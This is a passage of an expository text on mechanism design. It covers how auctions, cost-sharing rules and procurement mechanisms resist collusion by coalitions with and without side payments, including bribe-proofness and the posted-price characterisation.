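Even without side payments, a group can sometimes gain by deviating together when no member can gain alone. Suppose three voters choose new members for a club from three candidates, and anyone with at least two votes gets in. Each voter likes a different pair of candidates and dislikes the third so much that they would rather admit nobody than all three. Each voter's best individual strategy is to vote for the two candidates they like. But then all three candidates get two votes and are admitted, and every voter is worse off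 than if they had all voted for nobody.

The condition that excludes such cases is called sequential inclusion. For any two outcomes y and z, it compares the people who prefer y to z. Ann comes before Bob if Bob ranks below y everything that Ann ranks no higher than z. Sequential inclusion holds if, for any two of these people, at least one comes before the other, and the order has no cycles. Barberà and colleagues proved that if the condition holds for every combination of preferences people might have, every strategyproof rule is also weakly group strategyproof.

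To see why, suppose that a coalition could move the outcome from z to y by lying, and that every member prefers y.

1. Let the member who comes before all the others lie first, while everyone else is still truthful. Call the new outcome x. Since the rule is strategyproof, this member ranks x no higher than z.
2. By the condition, all the other members rank x below y. They are now a smaller coalition that can move the outcome from x to y and would like to.
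3. Repeat the step with the smaller coalition until only one member is left. That member can now gain by lying alone, which contradicts strategyproofness.

The condition fails for the club, but it holds when people choose the level of a single public good and each person has a favourite level and likes other levels less the further they are from it.

Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2016), in *Group strategy-proofness in private good economies*, found a similar structure shared by matching, house allocation, cost sharing and auctions. One of their requirements is a form of monotonicity, and Tierney (2022), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Matching with Transfers*, uses a version of it for pairs. In this version, if two people's preferences change so that each likes their own part of the chosen allocation better than before, relative to the alternatives, the mechanism must give both of them something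 at least as good as what they had. The result also requires a sufficiently varied set of possible preferences.

These positive results do not extend to auctions of packages. Tierney proves that if bidders can have any values for packages, no mechanism can always assign the goods efficiently, leave bidders who win nothing without payments, and prevent every pair of bidders from lying in a way that benefits both. The VCG auction has the first two properties, so it lacks the third, and even two losing bidders can sometimes gain by raising their bids together.

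Researchers are still finding new cases where strategyproofness and group strategyproofness coincide. *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* proves that they do for a widely studied matching procedure, under a condition on how one side of the market chooses among offers. An earlier, weaker condition guaranteed that the procedure was strategyproof but not that it was group strategyproof.

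### Sharing a cost

None of this yields the strong guarantee, which must also rule out lies that help another member of the coalition and leave the liar no worse off. Posted prices provide it because nobody's answer affects anyone else's price. Goldberg and Hartline show that prices can also depend on earlier answers if the seller approaches the buyers in a fixed order. Suppose there are enough units for everyone, and the seller offers one for 8 to A, who values it at 10. B's price is then 6 if A buys and 3 if A refuses. B would like A to refuse, but A would lose 2. In any coalition, the first member to answer falsely faces the same price as if everyone had been truthful, and so loses by lying.

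Ties are still a problem. If A valued the unit at exactly 8, A could refuse without losing anything and save B 3. The seller can fix this by treating an indifferent buyer as having given the answer that is better for later buyers.

Moulin (1999) and Moulin and Shenker (2001) developed a more useful family of mechanisms for sharing costs. Suppose a service costs C however many people use it. The mechanism finds the largest number k such that k people bid at least C/k, serves those people, and charges each of them C/k. Equivalently, the organiser asks everyone to pay an equal share, permanently drops those who refuse, and asks the rest again at the higher share until everyone left accepts.

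Mechanisms of this type are called cross-monotonic, meaning that a person's share never rises when more people join. Suppose a coalition lies and the share falls below C/k. The mechanism must now be serving more than k people. If they all valued the service at the new share or more, the mechanism would have served them all under truthful bidding. So at least one coalition member lied and now pays more than the service is worth to them. That member is strictly worse off, so the strong guarantee holds.

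Milgrom and Segal note that these mechanisms are clock auctions, but they do better than an ordinary ascending auction because of how participants can help each other. In an ascending auction, B can help A by leaving early, which is free. In cost sharing, leaving early only raises the shares of the people who stay, so B can help them only by staying in too long, which costs B money.

To keep this guarantee, the mechanism may have to turn away people it ought to serve. Suppose the service costs 1 and four people value it at just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, respectively.

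| Round | Share | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | the person with a value just under 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | the person with a value just under 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | the person with a value just under 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | the person with a value just under 1 |

The mechanism serves nobody. Serving all four people would create value of about 2.08 at a cost of 1, so about 1.08 of welfare is lost. With 100 people whose values continue the pattern down to just under 1/100, the loss is about 4.19.

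VCG would serve all four people in the example but collect no money, so the organiser would have to cover the whole cost. Even without the person who values the service most, the other three together value it at slightly more than 1, so no one person's presence changes the decision and nobody pays.

A mechanism can also meet the strong definition only because one colluder would lose a very small amount. Goldberg and Hartline describe a service that costs $100 and has 100 potential users. One values it at $0.99, 98 value it at $1, and the last values it at $100. If everyone bids truthfully, the last user pays $100 and gains nothing, and nobody else gets the service. If the first user bids $1, everyone gets it for $1. The last user then gains $99 and the first loses one cent. That loss is enough for the mechanism to satisfy the definition, but a side payment of two cents would leave both users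 better off.

Later work examined how much choice a designer has. Moulin showed that when the cost of serving one more person never rises as the group grows, the mechanisms that satisfy strong group strategyproofness and three further requirements are exactly the cross-monotonic ones. Pountourakis and Vidali (2010), in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, dropped the restriction on costs and found three conditions that are necessary and sufficient for the strong guarantee. The main one, fence monotonicity, generalises cross-monotonicity. They also proved that for some families of cost functions every strongly group strategyproof mechanism has an unbounded approximation ratio. Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan had earlier responded to such limits by adopting the weak guarantee, which admits a larger family of mechanisms.

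### Buying from several sellers

Hagen studied a buyer who wants many identical units from several sellers, each of whom pays more to produce each additional unit than the last. The buyer pays everyone the same price per unit and treats sellers with the same costs alike. Hagen proved that every strongly group strategyproof mechanism of this kind gives the sellers the same utilities as what he calls an n-price mechanism.

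1. With n sellers, the buyer announces n prices in advance, p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(n).
2. The buyer asks all the sellers whether they would supply at least one unit at the highest price, p(n). Those who refuse leave for good.
3. If m sellers remain, the buyer offers them p(m), and again those who refuse leave.
4. When everyone who is left accepts, each supplies as many units as they like at that price.

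Suppose there are three sellers, and the price is 10 with three sellers, 8 with two and 6 with one. Seller P can make a first unit for 5, a second for 7 and a third for 9. Seller Q can make a first unit for 7 and a second for 11. Seller R's first unit costs 12. R refuses 10, so the price falls to 8, which P and Q both accept. P supplies two units and earns 3 + 1 = 4, and Q supplies one and earns 1.

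P and Q would like a price of 10, at which P would earn 9 and Q would earn 3. They can get it only if R stays in and supplies a unit at a loss of 2. As in cost sharing, a larger group means better terms for everyone in it, but only someone who would lose by joining can enlarge it. An indifferent seller must stay in, for the reason given above for ties.

The price must not rise after a seller leaves, because otherwise someone who was slightly unwilling to sell at the current price would stay in and hope that others left first. The steps must also be fixed in advance, or a seller who was leaving anyway could choose a moment or an answer that kept the price high for the others.

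This flexibility often does not help the buyer. If the sellers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution and every unit is worth the same to the buyer, Hagen shows that a single fixed price does at least as well on average as any n-price mechanism. The price p(1) matters only when one seller is left. Each seller is equally likely to be the last, and the buyer learns nothing about that seller's costs from the others' refusals. The best price to offer is therefore the best price to offer an average seller at the start, and the same holds at every other step. Several prices can help only if the buyer knows beforehand that some sellers are likely to have lower costs than others.

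Two further results apply to all strongly group strategyproof mechanisms, including those with different prices for different sellers. If sellers can refuse to take part, there are always some costs at which the buyer gets nothing. In the example, this happens when every seller's first unit costs more than 10. This is a serious drawback for a car manufacturer that needs a certain number of wheel bearings. Hagen also proved that even if sellers cannot refuse, no such mechanism can always buy a given quantity from the sellers who can produce it most cheaply.

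Both results follow because the quantities of all the sellers determine all their payments. In a strategyproof mechanism, a seller who supplies the same quantity after two different reports must receive the same payment, or the seller would always send the report that pays more. Strong group strategyproofness extends this to groups, so a joint lie that leaves every member's quantity unchanged also leaves their payments unchanged.

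Now suppose the buyer needs one unit and there are two sellers. Seller 1 must then receive a fixed amount t if it supplies the unit and a fixed amount s (perhaps zero) if seller 2 does. Let seller 1's cost be 5.

- If seller 2's cost is 7, seller 1 should supply the unit. Seller 1 must not gain by claiming a cost of 8 and letting seller 2 do it, so t − 5 must be at least s.
- If seller 2's cost is 3, seller 2 should supply it. Seller 1 must not gain by claiming a cost of 2 and taking over, so s must be at least t − 5.

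Together these mean that t − s = 5. But if seller 1's cost were 5.50, the same argument would give t − s = 5.50, which is impossible because t and s are fixed. A second-price auction avoids the contradiction because the payment depends on the losing seller's bid, but this also lets the losing seller benefit a partner by raising its bid.

### Treating equal bidders equally

A seller with a single item could avoid collusion by offering it to one chosen bidder at a fixed price, but the other bidders would have reason to complain. Hagen (2019), in *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions*, asked whether an auction can be both strongly group strategyproof and symmetric, meaning that two bidders with the same value always get the same utility. The fixed-price offer has only the first property, and the second-price auction has only the second. An auction that never sells and never pays anyone has both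 properties, so Hagen looked only at non-trivial auctions, in which at least one bidder's utility can vary.

Such auctions exist if and only if there is a highest possible value and a gap between it and all the other possible values. This condition holds if values are whole dollars from 0 to 100, but not if they can be any number in that range.

In Hagen's construction for the whole-dollar case, if nobody reports 100, the seller keeps the item and no money changes hands. Otherwise the seller gives it to someone who reported 100, charges that person $99.50, and pays every other bidder $0.50. Every bidder then gains $0.50, the most this auction can give anyone, so nobody wants to change the outcome. When the item does not sell, every true value is $99 or less. A coalition could then force a sale only if one of its members reported 100, won, and paid $99.50, which is more than the item is worth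 to that member.

The proof that only trivial auctions work on a continuous range also uses rigidity. Each bidder's payment can depend only on who wins. Suppose all the bidders have the same value v and A wins, paying a fixed price p while every other bidder receives a fixed amount r. Symmetry requires v − p = r, which only one value of v satisfies. The same is true when B or C wins, so with three bidders the item sells at no more than three common values. The seller must therefore keep the item at some common values arbitrarily close to 100. Strong group strategyproofness also implies that if the seller keeps the item at some set of values, the seller keeps it when every bidder's value is lower, so the item never sells when all the values are below 100. In a strategyproof auction a bidder's utility cannot jump as their value changes, so a bidder with a value of exactly 100 can do no better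 than one with a value just below it. Every bidder's utility is therefore the same in all cases, and the auction is trivial.

Money comes in cents, so in practice the condition for such an auction to exist is easy to meet. But Hagen's auction is of little use to a seller, because it sells only to a bidder with the highest value anyone could have. Hagen did not determine whether a better auction exists when values are discrete.

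### Coin flips

A random choice between strategyproof auctions is still strategyproof, but Goldberg and Hartline showed that a random choice between strongly group-strategyproof auctions need not be strongly group strategyproof. A seller who randomizes to make collusion harder may therefore lose this property.

Their example has two bidders, D and E, and enough units for both. In one auction, D's price is always 10, and E's price is 10 if D bids more than 10 and 1 otherwise, so a tie at 10 counts as a refusal. D can lower E's price only by turning down an item worth more than 10 to D, which would leave D worse off, so the auction is strongly group strategyproof. The seller flips a coin to choose between this auction and one with the roles of D and E exchanged.

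Suppose both bidders value a unit at 11. If they bid truthfully, each buys at 10 and gains 1, whichever way the coin falls. If they both bid 2, the bidder with the fixed price of 10 gets nothing, and the other buys at 1 and gains 10. Before the coin flip, each is equally likely to be the one who buys, so each expects to gain 5. Both are strictly better off, so the combined auction fails even the weak guarantee. The seller's revenue falls from 20 to 1. In either auction alone, one bidder would have to give up a gain of 1 to benefit the other. In the combined auction, both bidders share that risk equally and expect to gain, so they can collude without side payments.

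Randomness can also help. Goldberg and Hartline modified the k-unit second-price auction so that it runs as usual with probability 1 − ε. With the small remaining probability ε, the seller picks k bidders at random and offers each a unit at a random price, which can be any positive number. A losing bidder who lowers their bid to reduce the winners' price now risks missing a good offer, and so expects to lose by helping them. The modified auction is strongly group strategyproof in expectation, provided that coalitions choose their bids without randomizing.

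However, the deterrent is tiny. If A, B and C compete for one item and ε is 1%, B has a one-in-three chance of an offer in the rare case, and that offer is worth at most 7 to B. Bidding 0 therefore loses B less than 0.03 on average, while A gains almost 3. Goldberg and Hartline doubted that their auction was much harder to rig than the original.

It also fails if the coalition randomises. Suppose there is one item, the values are 10, 9 and 1, and ε is negligible. Under truthful bidding, the bidder with value 10 gains 1 and the other two gain nothing. If the top two instead each bid a random amount between 1 and 2, each wins half the time and pays at most 2, so the bidder with value 10 expects to gain at least 4 and the bidder with value 9 at least 3.5.

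The same trick works against the ordinary second-price auction. Suppose A and B use a lottery to choose which one of them will bid, with A chosen three times out of four. A's expected gain rises from 3 to 0.75 × 6 = 4.50, and B's rises from 0 to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. The proof that the auction is weakly group strategyproof relied on having only one winner, and a lottery lets two people share the chance of winning.

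Such a plan works only if the coalition can enforce it. When it is B's turn and B bids 7, A can bid 10, win the item for 7 and gain 3 instead of nothing. The bidder with value 10 in Goldberg and Hartline's example could likewise bid 3 every time and always win.

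## Coalitions that can pay one another

Strong group strategyproofness no longer prevents collusion once the members of a coalition can pay one another. In the 100-person cost-sharing example from Goldberg and Hartline, the first user loses one cent by reporting $1 instead of $0.99, and the last user gains $99. If the last user pays the first any amount between one cent and $99, both are better off.

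Prices that depend on earlier buyers' answers have the same weakness. If A loses 2 by refusing an offer, and the refusal lowers B's price from 6 to 3, then B, who would buy at either price, can pay A 2.50 to refuse.

### Bribe-proofness and t-truthfulness

Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, proposed a minimal test for collusion with side payments. A mechanism is bribe-proof if no participant can pay another to misreport with a net gain to both. Write $u_i(b)$ and $u_j(b)$ for the utilities of i and j when i reports b and everyone else's report stays fixed. If i's true value is v, bribe-proofness requires

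$$u_j(b) - u_j(v) \le u_i(v) - u_i(b).$$

The definition requires that j never gain more from i's lie than i loses by telling it. It includes ordinary strategyproofness as the case where i and j are the same person.

Goldberg and Hartline's version allows for larger coalitions. A mechanism is t-truthful if no coalition of up to t members can raise its total utility by misreporting, whatever the outsiders bid. A 2-truthful mechanism is always bribe-proof, but the reverse is less obvious, because 2-truthfulness also rules out gains from lies by both members of the pair, while in a bribe only one lies.

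Schummer deliberately chose the weaker condition. A large group may be unable to learn its members' values and coordinate their lies, so a condition that covers every coalition may be stricter than a designer needs. But two people who can coordinate a lie can probably also arrange a payment. And if the weaker condition rules out nearly every mechanism, so does any stronger one.

### Why resisting pairs leaves only posted prices

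Goldberg and Hartline proved that, for bidders who either win or lose, a mechanism is 2-truthful exactly when it is a posted price, meaning that each bidder's chance of winning depends only on that bidder's own bid.

The reason is easiest to see in an auction without randomness. If everyone else's bids are fixed, B's utility stays the same as long as B's bid doesn't cross B's critical value. If such a change in B's bid affected A's utility, A could pay B a small sum to choose the bid that is better for A, as in the second-price auction.

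If B's bid crosses the critical value, B switches between winning and losing. Suppose this raised A's utility by 1. If B's true value were within 0.10 of the critical value, B would lose at most 0.10 by switching, so A could pay B 0.50 to switch and both would gain. In an auction that resists such coalitions, B's bid therefore cannot affect A's utility in this way either.

Randomness might seem to offer a way out. If B's chance of winning rises gradually with the bid, every lie costs B something. Let x(b) be this chance, with the other bids fixed. The payment rule for strategyproof auctions implies that a bidder with value v who bids a higher amount b loses

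$$(b-v)\,x(b) - \int_v^b x(z)\,dz \;\le\; (b-v)\,[x(b)-x(v)].$$

The inequality holds because x never falls as the bid rises, so the integral is at least (b − v)x(v). The rest of the proof shows that these losses are too small to stop a bribe.

1. Since the mechanism is 2-truthful, A's gain when B bids b instead of v is at most B's loss, and so at most (b − v)[x(b) − x(v)].
2. Cut the range from v to b into k equal steps. A's utility depends on what B bids and not on B's true value, so A's gain over the whole range is the sum of the gains over the steps.
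3. For each step, consider a bidder B whose true value is at the bottom of the step and who bids the top. The bound applies to this lie too. A's gain over the step is therefore at most (b − v)/k times the rise in x over that step.
4. The rises add up to x(b) − x(v), so A's total gain is at most (b − v)[x(b) − x(v)]/k.
5. This is true for every k, so A's gain cannot be positive. The same argument for lower bids shows that A cannot gain when B moves from b to v. A's utility therefore does not depend on B's bid.
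6. The conclusion holds whatever A's value is. A's truthful utility is the area under A's own chance-of-winning curve up to A's value, so B's bid cannot move that curve. Repeating the argument for every other bidder shows that A's chance depends only on A's bid.

For example, suppose B's chance of winning is one-tenth of B's bid, up to a bid of 10. If B overbids by d, B loses d²/20. The table shows how much A could gain when B bids 10 instead of 0.

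| Number of steps | B's loss per step | Limit on A's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

Each step in this argument concerns a different true value that B might have had, not another lie in a sequence. A 2-truthful mechanism must make the bribe unprofitable in every case.

Conversely, under posted prices, no member's bid affects any other member's utility, so a coalition of any size maximizes its total utility when each member maximizes their own by bidding truthfully. A mechanism that resists pairs therefore resists every coalition. Green and Laffont had already shown that efficient mechanisms for public projects fail against coalitions of every size, but the posted-price theorem doesn't assume efficiency.

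Making bribery expensive does not help much either. Schummer notes that his results still hold if part of every bribe is lost, as long as the recipient gets some of it. In the proof above, if B receives only a tenth of what A pays, the limit on A's gain is ten times larger but still shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller.

Bu (2016), in *Joint misrepresentation with bribes*, also proved that posted prices are the only non-trivial rules that leave uninterested people unaffected, give no buyer a reason to envy another, and prevent groups from gaining by lying together and paying one another. The result allows for buyers whose utility is not just value minus payment. Bu calls the last property strong group strategy-proofness, but other authors use that name for protection against joint lies by groups whose members can't pay one another.

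### Posted prices when supply is limited

A posted price is safe from bribery if there are enough units for everyone who might accept. With one item, whether it is safe also depends on how the seller chooses among willing buyers. Suppose A, B and C value the item at 10, 7 and 4, and the seller posts a price of 5 and draws lots among those who accept. A and B each have an even chance of winning, so they expect to gain 2.50 and 1. If A pays B to refuse, A gets the item for certain and gains 5 before the bribe, which is 1.50 more than A and B together expected to gain.

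Colluders who can also pass the item to one another may instead accept too often. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that they overbid to win more of the units. In the example, C can accept the price of 5 despite valuing the item at 4, then pass it to A if C wins. This raises the pair's chance of winning from one-half to two-thirds and lowers B's from one-half to one-third. The seller still collects 5.

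Bidders who can pay one another can still manipulate a sale that offers the item to them in a fixed order, each at a personal price set in advance, until one accepts. Shinozaki (2022) proved in *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money* that this is the only way to sell a single item that is strongly group strategyproof and never affects people who have no use for the item. Suppose A is offered the item first at a price of 8, and B is next at 6. A values the item at 8.50 and B values it at 7. If A refuses, A loses 0.50 and B gains 1, so both are better off if B pays A 0.75 to refuse.

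For an auction to be 2-truthful, the seller must decide who gets an offer before hearing any bids. For example, the seller could draw one bidder at random, offer that bidder the item at a fixed price, and keep the item if the bidder refuses. The seller cannot then offer it to someone else, because the second bidder would have a reason to pay the first to refuse.

### Schummer's theorem for other decisions

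Schummer's results cover many kinds of decision, such as how much of a public good to provide or how to assign jobs. A planner chooses one outcome from a set and pays or charges each participant. Every participant has a private type, which determines how much they value each outcome.

Schummer's central result is that, under a bribe-proof rule, participant j's payoff varies continuously with participant i's report. If j's payoff jumped at some report, an i whose true type was close to the jump could trigger it with almost no loss, and j would pay i to do so. To prove that i's report has no effect at all on j's payoff, Schummer needed conditions on the possible types.

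- **Connected types.** A continuous path of possible types links any possible type to any other.
- **Finitely many outcomes, or smoothly connected types.** In the second case, the value of every outcome changes smoothly along the path, at a bounded rate.

When both conditions hold, nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's report. The argument is short when there are finitely many outcomes. A small enough change in i's report gives i a result that i likes exactly as much as the truthful one, so i loses nothing by lying. If the lie raised j's payoff, j would pay i to tell it, so no small change in i's report can raise j's payoff. This is true wherever i's report starts, so every point along a path of reports is a local maximum of j's payoff, and a continuous function with this property is constant along the path.

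A third condition gives a stronger result. Schummer calls the set of types monotonically closed if, for any possible type and any outcome, there is another possible type that likes that outcome more relative to every other outcome. The rule must then be constant, with the same outcome and the same payments whatever anyone reports. Mizukami (2003), in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*, proved the same result under a condition weaker than monotonical closedness, without requiring finitely many outcomes or smoothly connected types.

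The outcome under posted prices is not constant, because buyers can accept or refuse. The stronger result doesn't apply because a buyer who doesn't get the item doesn't care who does. Whatever A's type, A never prefers "B wins" to "C wins", so the third condition fails. Without that condition, Schummer's theorem implies that each participant always gets whatever they like best among the results the rule can produce.

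In his example, two neighbouring offices each have an air conditioner. The first office's machine is noisy, and running it does harm worth 1 to the occupant of the second office, whose own machine is quiet. A bribe-proof rule lets the first occupant run the noisy machine for a payment of 1 to the neighbour, and lets the neighbour run the quiet one freely. The payment exactly compensates for the noise, so the neighbour has no reason to bribe anyone. This works only because everyone knows how much harm the noise does. If only the neighbour knew this, the payment would have to depend on the neighbour's report, which would make bribes possible.

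The result does not hold without the conditions on types. Suppose people choose the level of a public good, and each loses 1 for every unit between the chosen level and their favourite. The rule picks the median favourite and neither charges nor pays anyone. With favourites of 2, 5 and 9, it picks 5. If the median person reported 6, the person at 9 would gain 1 and the median person would lose 1, so no bribe could leave both better off. The rule is bribe-proof, although one person's report can affect everyone else.

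The median rule does not resist larger groups. If people's favourites are 1, 2, 5, 9 and 9, and the person at 5 reports 6, the two people at 9 gain 2 in total, which is enough to cover that person's loss of 1.

The rule also stops being bribe-proof when the assumptions about preferences are relaxed. If some people care more than others about each unit, they can bribe a median person who cares less. If people barely mind a small departure from their favourite level, a median person will accept a small bribe to change the level slightly. Bribery also becomes possible if the level has to be a whole number. A median person whose favourite is 5.4 loses only 0.2 when the level is 6 instead of 5, while someone whose favourite is 9 gains 1.

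### What posted prices cost

A seller who posts prices has to guess what buyers will pay. Goldberg and Hartline measured how much profit a seller can lose by guessing when copies of a good, such as a digital file, are free and unlimited and every buyer's value lies between 1 and h. Their benchmark was the profit from the best single price a seller could choose knowing all the values. In the worst case, any posted-price mechanism earns at most that profit divided by ln h.

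To see why, suppose all n buyers have the same random value V, which exceeds v with probability 1/v for 1 ≤ v < h and equals h with the remaining probability 1/h. A seller who posts a price p between 1 and h sells to each buyer with probability 1/p, so the expected profit per buyer is always 1. A seller who knew V would charge V and earn 1 + ln h per buyer on average. So for at least one value of V, the posted price earns at most 1/(1 + ln h) of the best profit.

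If buyers' values range from 1 to h, the seller can guarantee an average revenue of 1/(1 + ln h) of their total value by offering everyone the same randomly chosen price. The price is 1 with probability 1/(1 + ln h), and otherwise it is drawn from between 1 and h with density proportional to 1/p. A buyer with value v then pays v/(1 + ln h) on average. The seller's share is about 18% when h is 100 and about 13% when h is 1,000.

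Posted prices can be efficient when copies are free and unlimited, because the seller can give them away. Goldberg and Hartline proved that no posted-price mechanism can guarantee any constant share of the greatest possible value when supply is limited. Suppose a posted-price auction of one item to three bidders guaranteed half of that value. If one bidder valued the item at 1 and the others valued it at 0, that bidder would have to win at least half the time. But a bidder's chance of winning can't depend on the others' bids. If all three valued the item at 1, each would still win at least half the time, and the seller would need at least one and a half items on average. With n bidders, the guarantee can't exceed 1/n, which the seller can achieve by giving the item to a random bidder.

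These are worst cases, and a seller who knows how values are distributed can do better. Even then, preventing collusion can cost the seller more than the collusion would. Suppose three bidders have values spread uniformly between 0 and 12. In a 2-truthful auction of one item, the bidders' chances of winning can't add up to more than one, so the seller earns no more than from a single bidder. The best price for a single bidder is 6, which earns 3 on average. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 7.56 earns 5.67 on average if all three bidders collude, and at least as much if fewer do. This example illustrates Hagen's point that a designer may do better by tolerating some collusion.

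### When coalitions can also trade the goods

A mechanism is reallocation-proof if no coalition gains even when its members can exchange money and the goods afterwards. For a buyer who wants many identical units from several sellers, Hagen proved that a mechanism is reallocation-proof if and only if the buyer sets a single price per unit in advance and each seller supplies as many units as they like at that price. The buyer may also pay or charge each seller a fixed sum.

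The proof starts from the fact that reallocation-proofness implies bribe-proofness, so each seller must face a menu of quantities and payments that no other seller's report can change. The menus can still differ between sellers, who can exploit the differences by trading. Suppose the buyer offers seller P 10 for one more unit and offers seller Q only 8. The unit would cost P 12 to make and Q 9, so neither supplies it if both report their costs honestly. But if P promises the unit for 10 and pays Q 9.50 to make it, both gain 0.50. The only way to prevent this is to offer the same price for every extra unit.

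Hagen's argument also rules out fixed orders, which are bribe-proof because no seller's report affects the outcome. Suppose the buyer orders one unit each from P and Q, P's unit costs 9 to make, and Q could make a second unit for 6. P can pay Q 7.50 to make P's unit. The buyer still gets two units for the same money, and they cost 3 less to produce. Hagen acknowledges that a designer may have no reason to prevent this kind of collusion. But a buyer who uses fixed orders can't be sure that the sellers will make such a deal, and if they don't, P makes its own unit at the higher cost.

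The result carries over to selling, where it is even more restrictive if supply is limited. With a single item, a bidder's chance of winning can't depend on the others' bids, so the winner will sometimes value the item less than another bidder. The two can then gain by trading it. A seller who insists on reallocation-proofness therefore can't sell the item when there are several bidders. Such resale may do no harm, however. If the seller draws C at random and asks for 5, C will refuse when acting alone, but will buy the item on behalf of A if they collude, and the seller gets 5 instead of nothing.

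Reallocation is not always possible. Hagen gives the example of municipalities that share the cost of a water network and cannot trade their connections. Without reallocation, bribe-proofness is enough, and prices can differ between buyers.

### When there are gaps between possible values

The proof of the posted-price theorem requires that a bidder's value can lie just above or below any given bid. If there are gaps between the possible values, better auctions can exist. For example, suppose every bidder values an item at either 4 or 10. The seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and gives the item to the first who reports 10, or to the first in the order if nobody does. The winner pays 4.

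This auction always sells to someone with the highest value, and no coalition can gain from side payments. A bidder who values the item at 4 gets zero whether they win or lose, so a coalition's total payoff is 6 if a member with a value of 10 wins, and zero otherwise. If the coalition reports truthfully, its members with a value of 10 can all lose only to an outsider who reported 10 and comes before them in the order. A false report could then move the item only to someone before that outsider, and everyone there values it at 4.

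The auction is not a posted price, because B's chance of winning depends on A's report. If A and B both value the item at 10 and A reports 4, B gains 6 and A loses 6, so they have nothing to share. A bidder who valued the item at 4.10 would lose only 0.10 by reporting 4, but 4.10 is not a possible value here. Adding 7 as a possible value is enough to make the rule fail. If A comes first in the order and values the item at 7, A can report 10, beat a rival who values it at 10, and gain 3.

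*Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains* (2015) gives a general method for constructing bribeproof mechanisms when participants have two possible values. For several natural problems, this method yields the only bribeproof mechanism, and no such mechanism exists on more general domains.

Gaps can also leave a bribe-proof rule open to joint lies. Schummer describes a rule for two people who each have two possible types. At one pair of types, both get zero if they tell the truth. If one lies, the liar loses 10 and the other gains 2, so no bribe is worthwhile. If both lie, each gains 1 without any payment. The rule is therefore bribe-proof but not 2-truthful.

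### Whether colluders can trust and find one another

Schummer assumes that the briber pays as promised and that the bribed person lies as promised, which he describes as the planner's worst case. This matters when the lie costs the liar something. In the 100-person example, if the last user pays two cents in advance, the first user can keep the money, report $0.99 anyway and avoid losing a cent. If payment is due afterwards, the last user can refuse to pay. The assumption matters much less in a second-price auction, where a bribed loser has nothing to gain by breaking the deal.

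Serizawa (2005), in *Pairwise Strategy-Proofness and Self-Enforcing Manipulation*, proposed counting only those schemes by pairs in which neither partner wants to betray the other. This requirement is much weaker than full group strategyproofness, but in the economies Serizawa studied (public goods, exchange and the division of a fixed amount) it still leads to rules that other researchers had already derived from different requirements. Shinozaki found the same for the sale of a single item. The designer must offer the item at fixed prices in a fixed order, whether guarding against all coalitions, all pairs or only pairs who can trust each other. These results concern schemes without side payments, so they do not show how much a designer could gain if bribes had to be self-enforcing.

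Colluders may also fear getting caught. Hagen argues that firms may avoid side deals in money or goods because antitrust authorities can detect them relatively easily. A designer who expects this needs only a guarantee against coalitions that don't make side payments, and can use prices that depend on how many sellers remain.

Finally, a bribe requires some knowledge of the other person's value. Even if participants know only their neighbours' types, Schummer's theorem still implies that no one's payoff can depend on a neighbour's report. Pairs who do not know each other's types are less of a threat, and some VCG mechanisms for choosing between two outcomes can resist bribery between them.

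## Weaker guarantees that allow useful auctions

A seller who finds posted prices too costly can instead give up one of the premises of the posted-price theorem, without knowing how values are distributed. Goldberg and Hartline loosened the premise that collusion must never benefit a coalition, even on average. They call an auction t-truthful with high probability if, for any coalition of up to t members, the auction's coin flips will probably leave no joint lie that raises the coalition's total utility.

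### Making collusion unlikely to pay

Suppose a seller chooses a price by counting how many people bid at least that much. Five colluders can change the count by at most five, so if the seller rounds it coarsely, they usually will not change the rounded count.

To round a count, the seller draws a random number y between 0 and 1 and marks a grid of points at $2^{j+y}$ for every whole number j, so that each point is twice the one before. With y = 0.3, the grid includes 39.4, 78.8 and 157.6. Suppose 100 people bid at least 9. Whatever the five colluders do, the count stays between 95 and 105, and every number in that range rounds down to 78.8. With y = 0.68, however, the grid includes 102.5, and the colluders may be able to choose whether the count rounds to 51.3 or 102.5.

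The colluders have a chance only if a grid point falls between 95 and 105. For a count of n and t colluders, the probability of this is

$$\log_2\frac{n+t}{n-t},$$

which is 14% here and 1.4% if the count is 1,000. The grid has to be random because colluders who knew where the points were could tell when the count was close to one.

Goldberg and Hartline used this to sell a good with unlimited free copies.

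1. The seller fixes a ladder of prices in advance, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27.
2. For each price, the seller counts the bids at or above it and rounds the count down to the grid.
3. The seller multiplies each price by its rounded count and picks the price with the largest product. Everyone who bid at least that price gets a copy and pays it.

Rounding the count reduces the seller's revenue by at most a factor of 2, and sticking to the ladder reduces it by at most a factor of 3. The auction is therefore guaranteed to earn at least a sixth of what the best single price would have earned, however widely the values are spread, whereas no posted price has such a guarantee.

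Suppose 105 buyers value a copy at 10 and 145 value it at 5, and y is 0.68. At a price of 9, the count of 105 rounds down to 102.5, and the price times the rounded count is 923. At a price of 3, the count of 250 rounds down to 205 and the product is 615, so the seller charges 9. If three of the buyers who value a copy at 10 bid 5 instead, the count at 9 falls to 102, which rounds down to 51.3, and the product drops to 461. The seller then charges 3, the three colluders still get their copies, and their joint gain rises from 3 to 21.

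The plan works only if a grid point falls between 102 and 105, which happens about 4% of the time. About 71% of the time the price stays at 9, and the three lose their copies because they bid 5. On average the plan costs them about 1.37. But if the three valued a copy at 9.10, losing their copies would cost them only 0.30 in total and a success would still gain them 18, so they would gain about 0.54 on average. The posted-price theorem implies that cases like this exist, because it also covers auctions that resist collusion only on average. Goldberg and Hartline's guarantee limits how often collusion is profitable, but a coalition with little to lose may still collude. Even a single bidder can occasionally change a rounded count, so the auction is not strictly strategyproof either.

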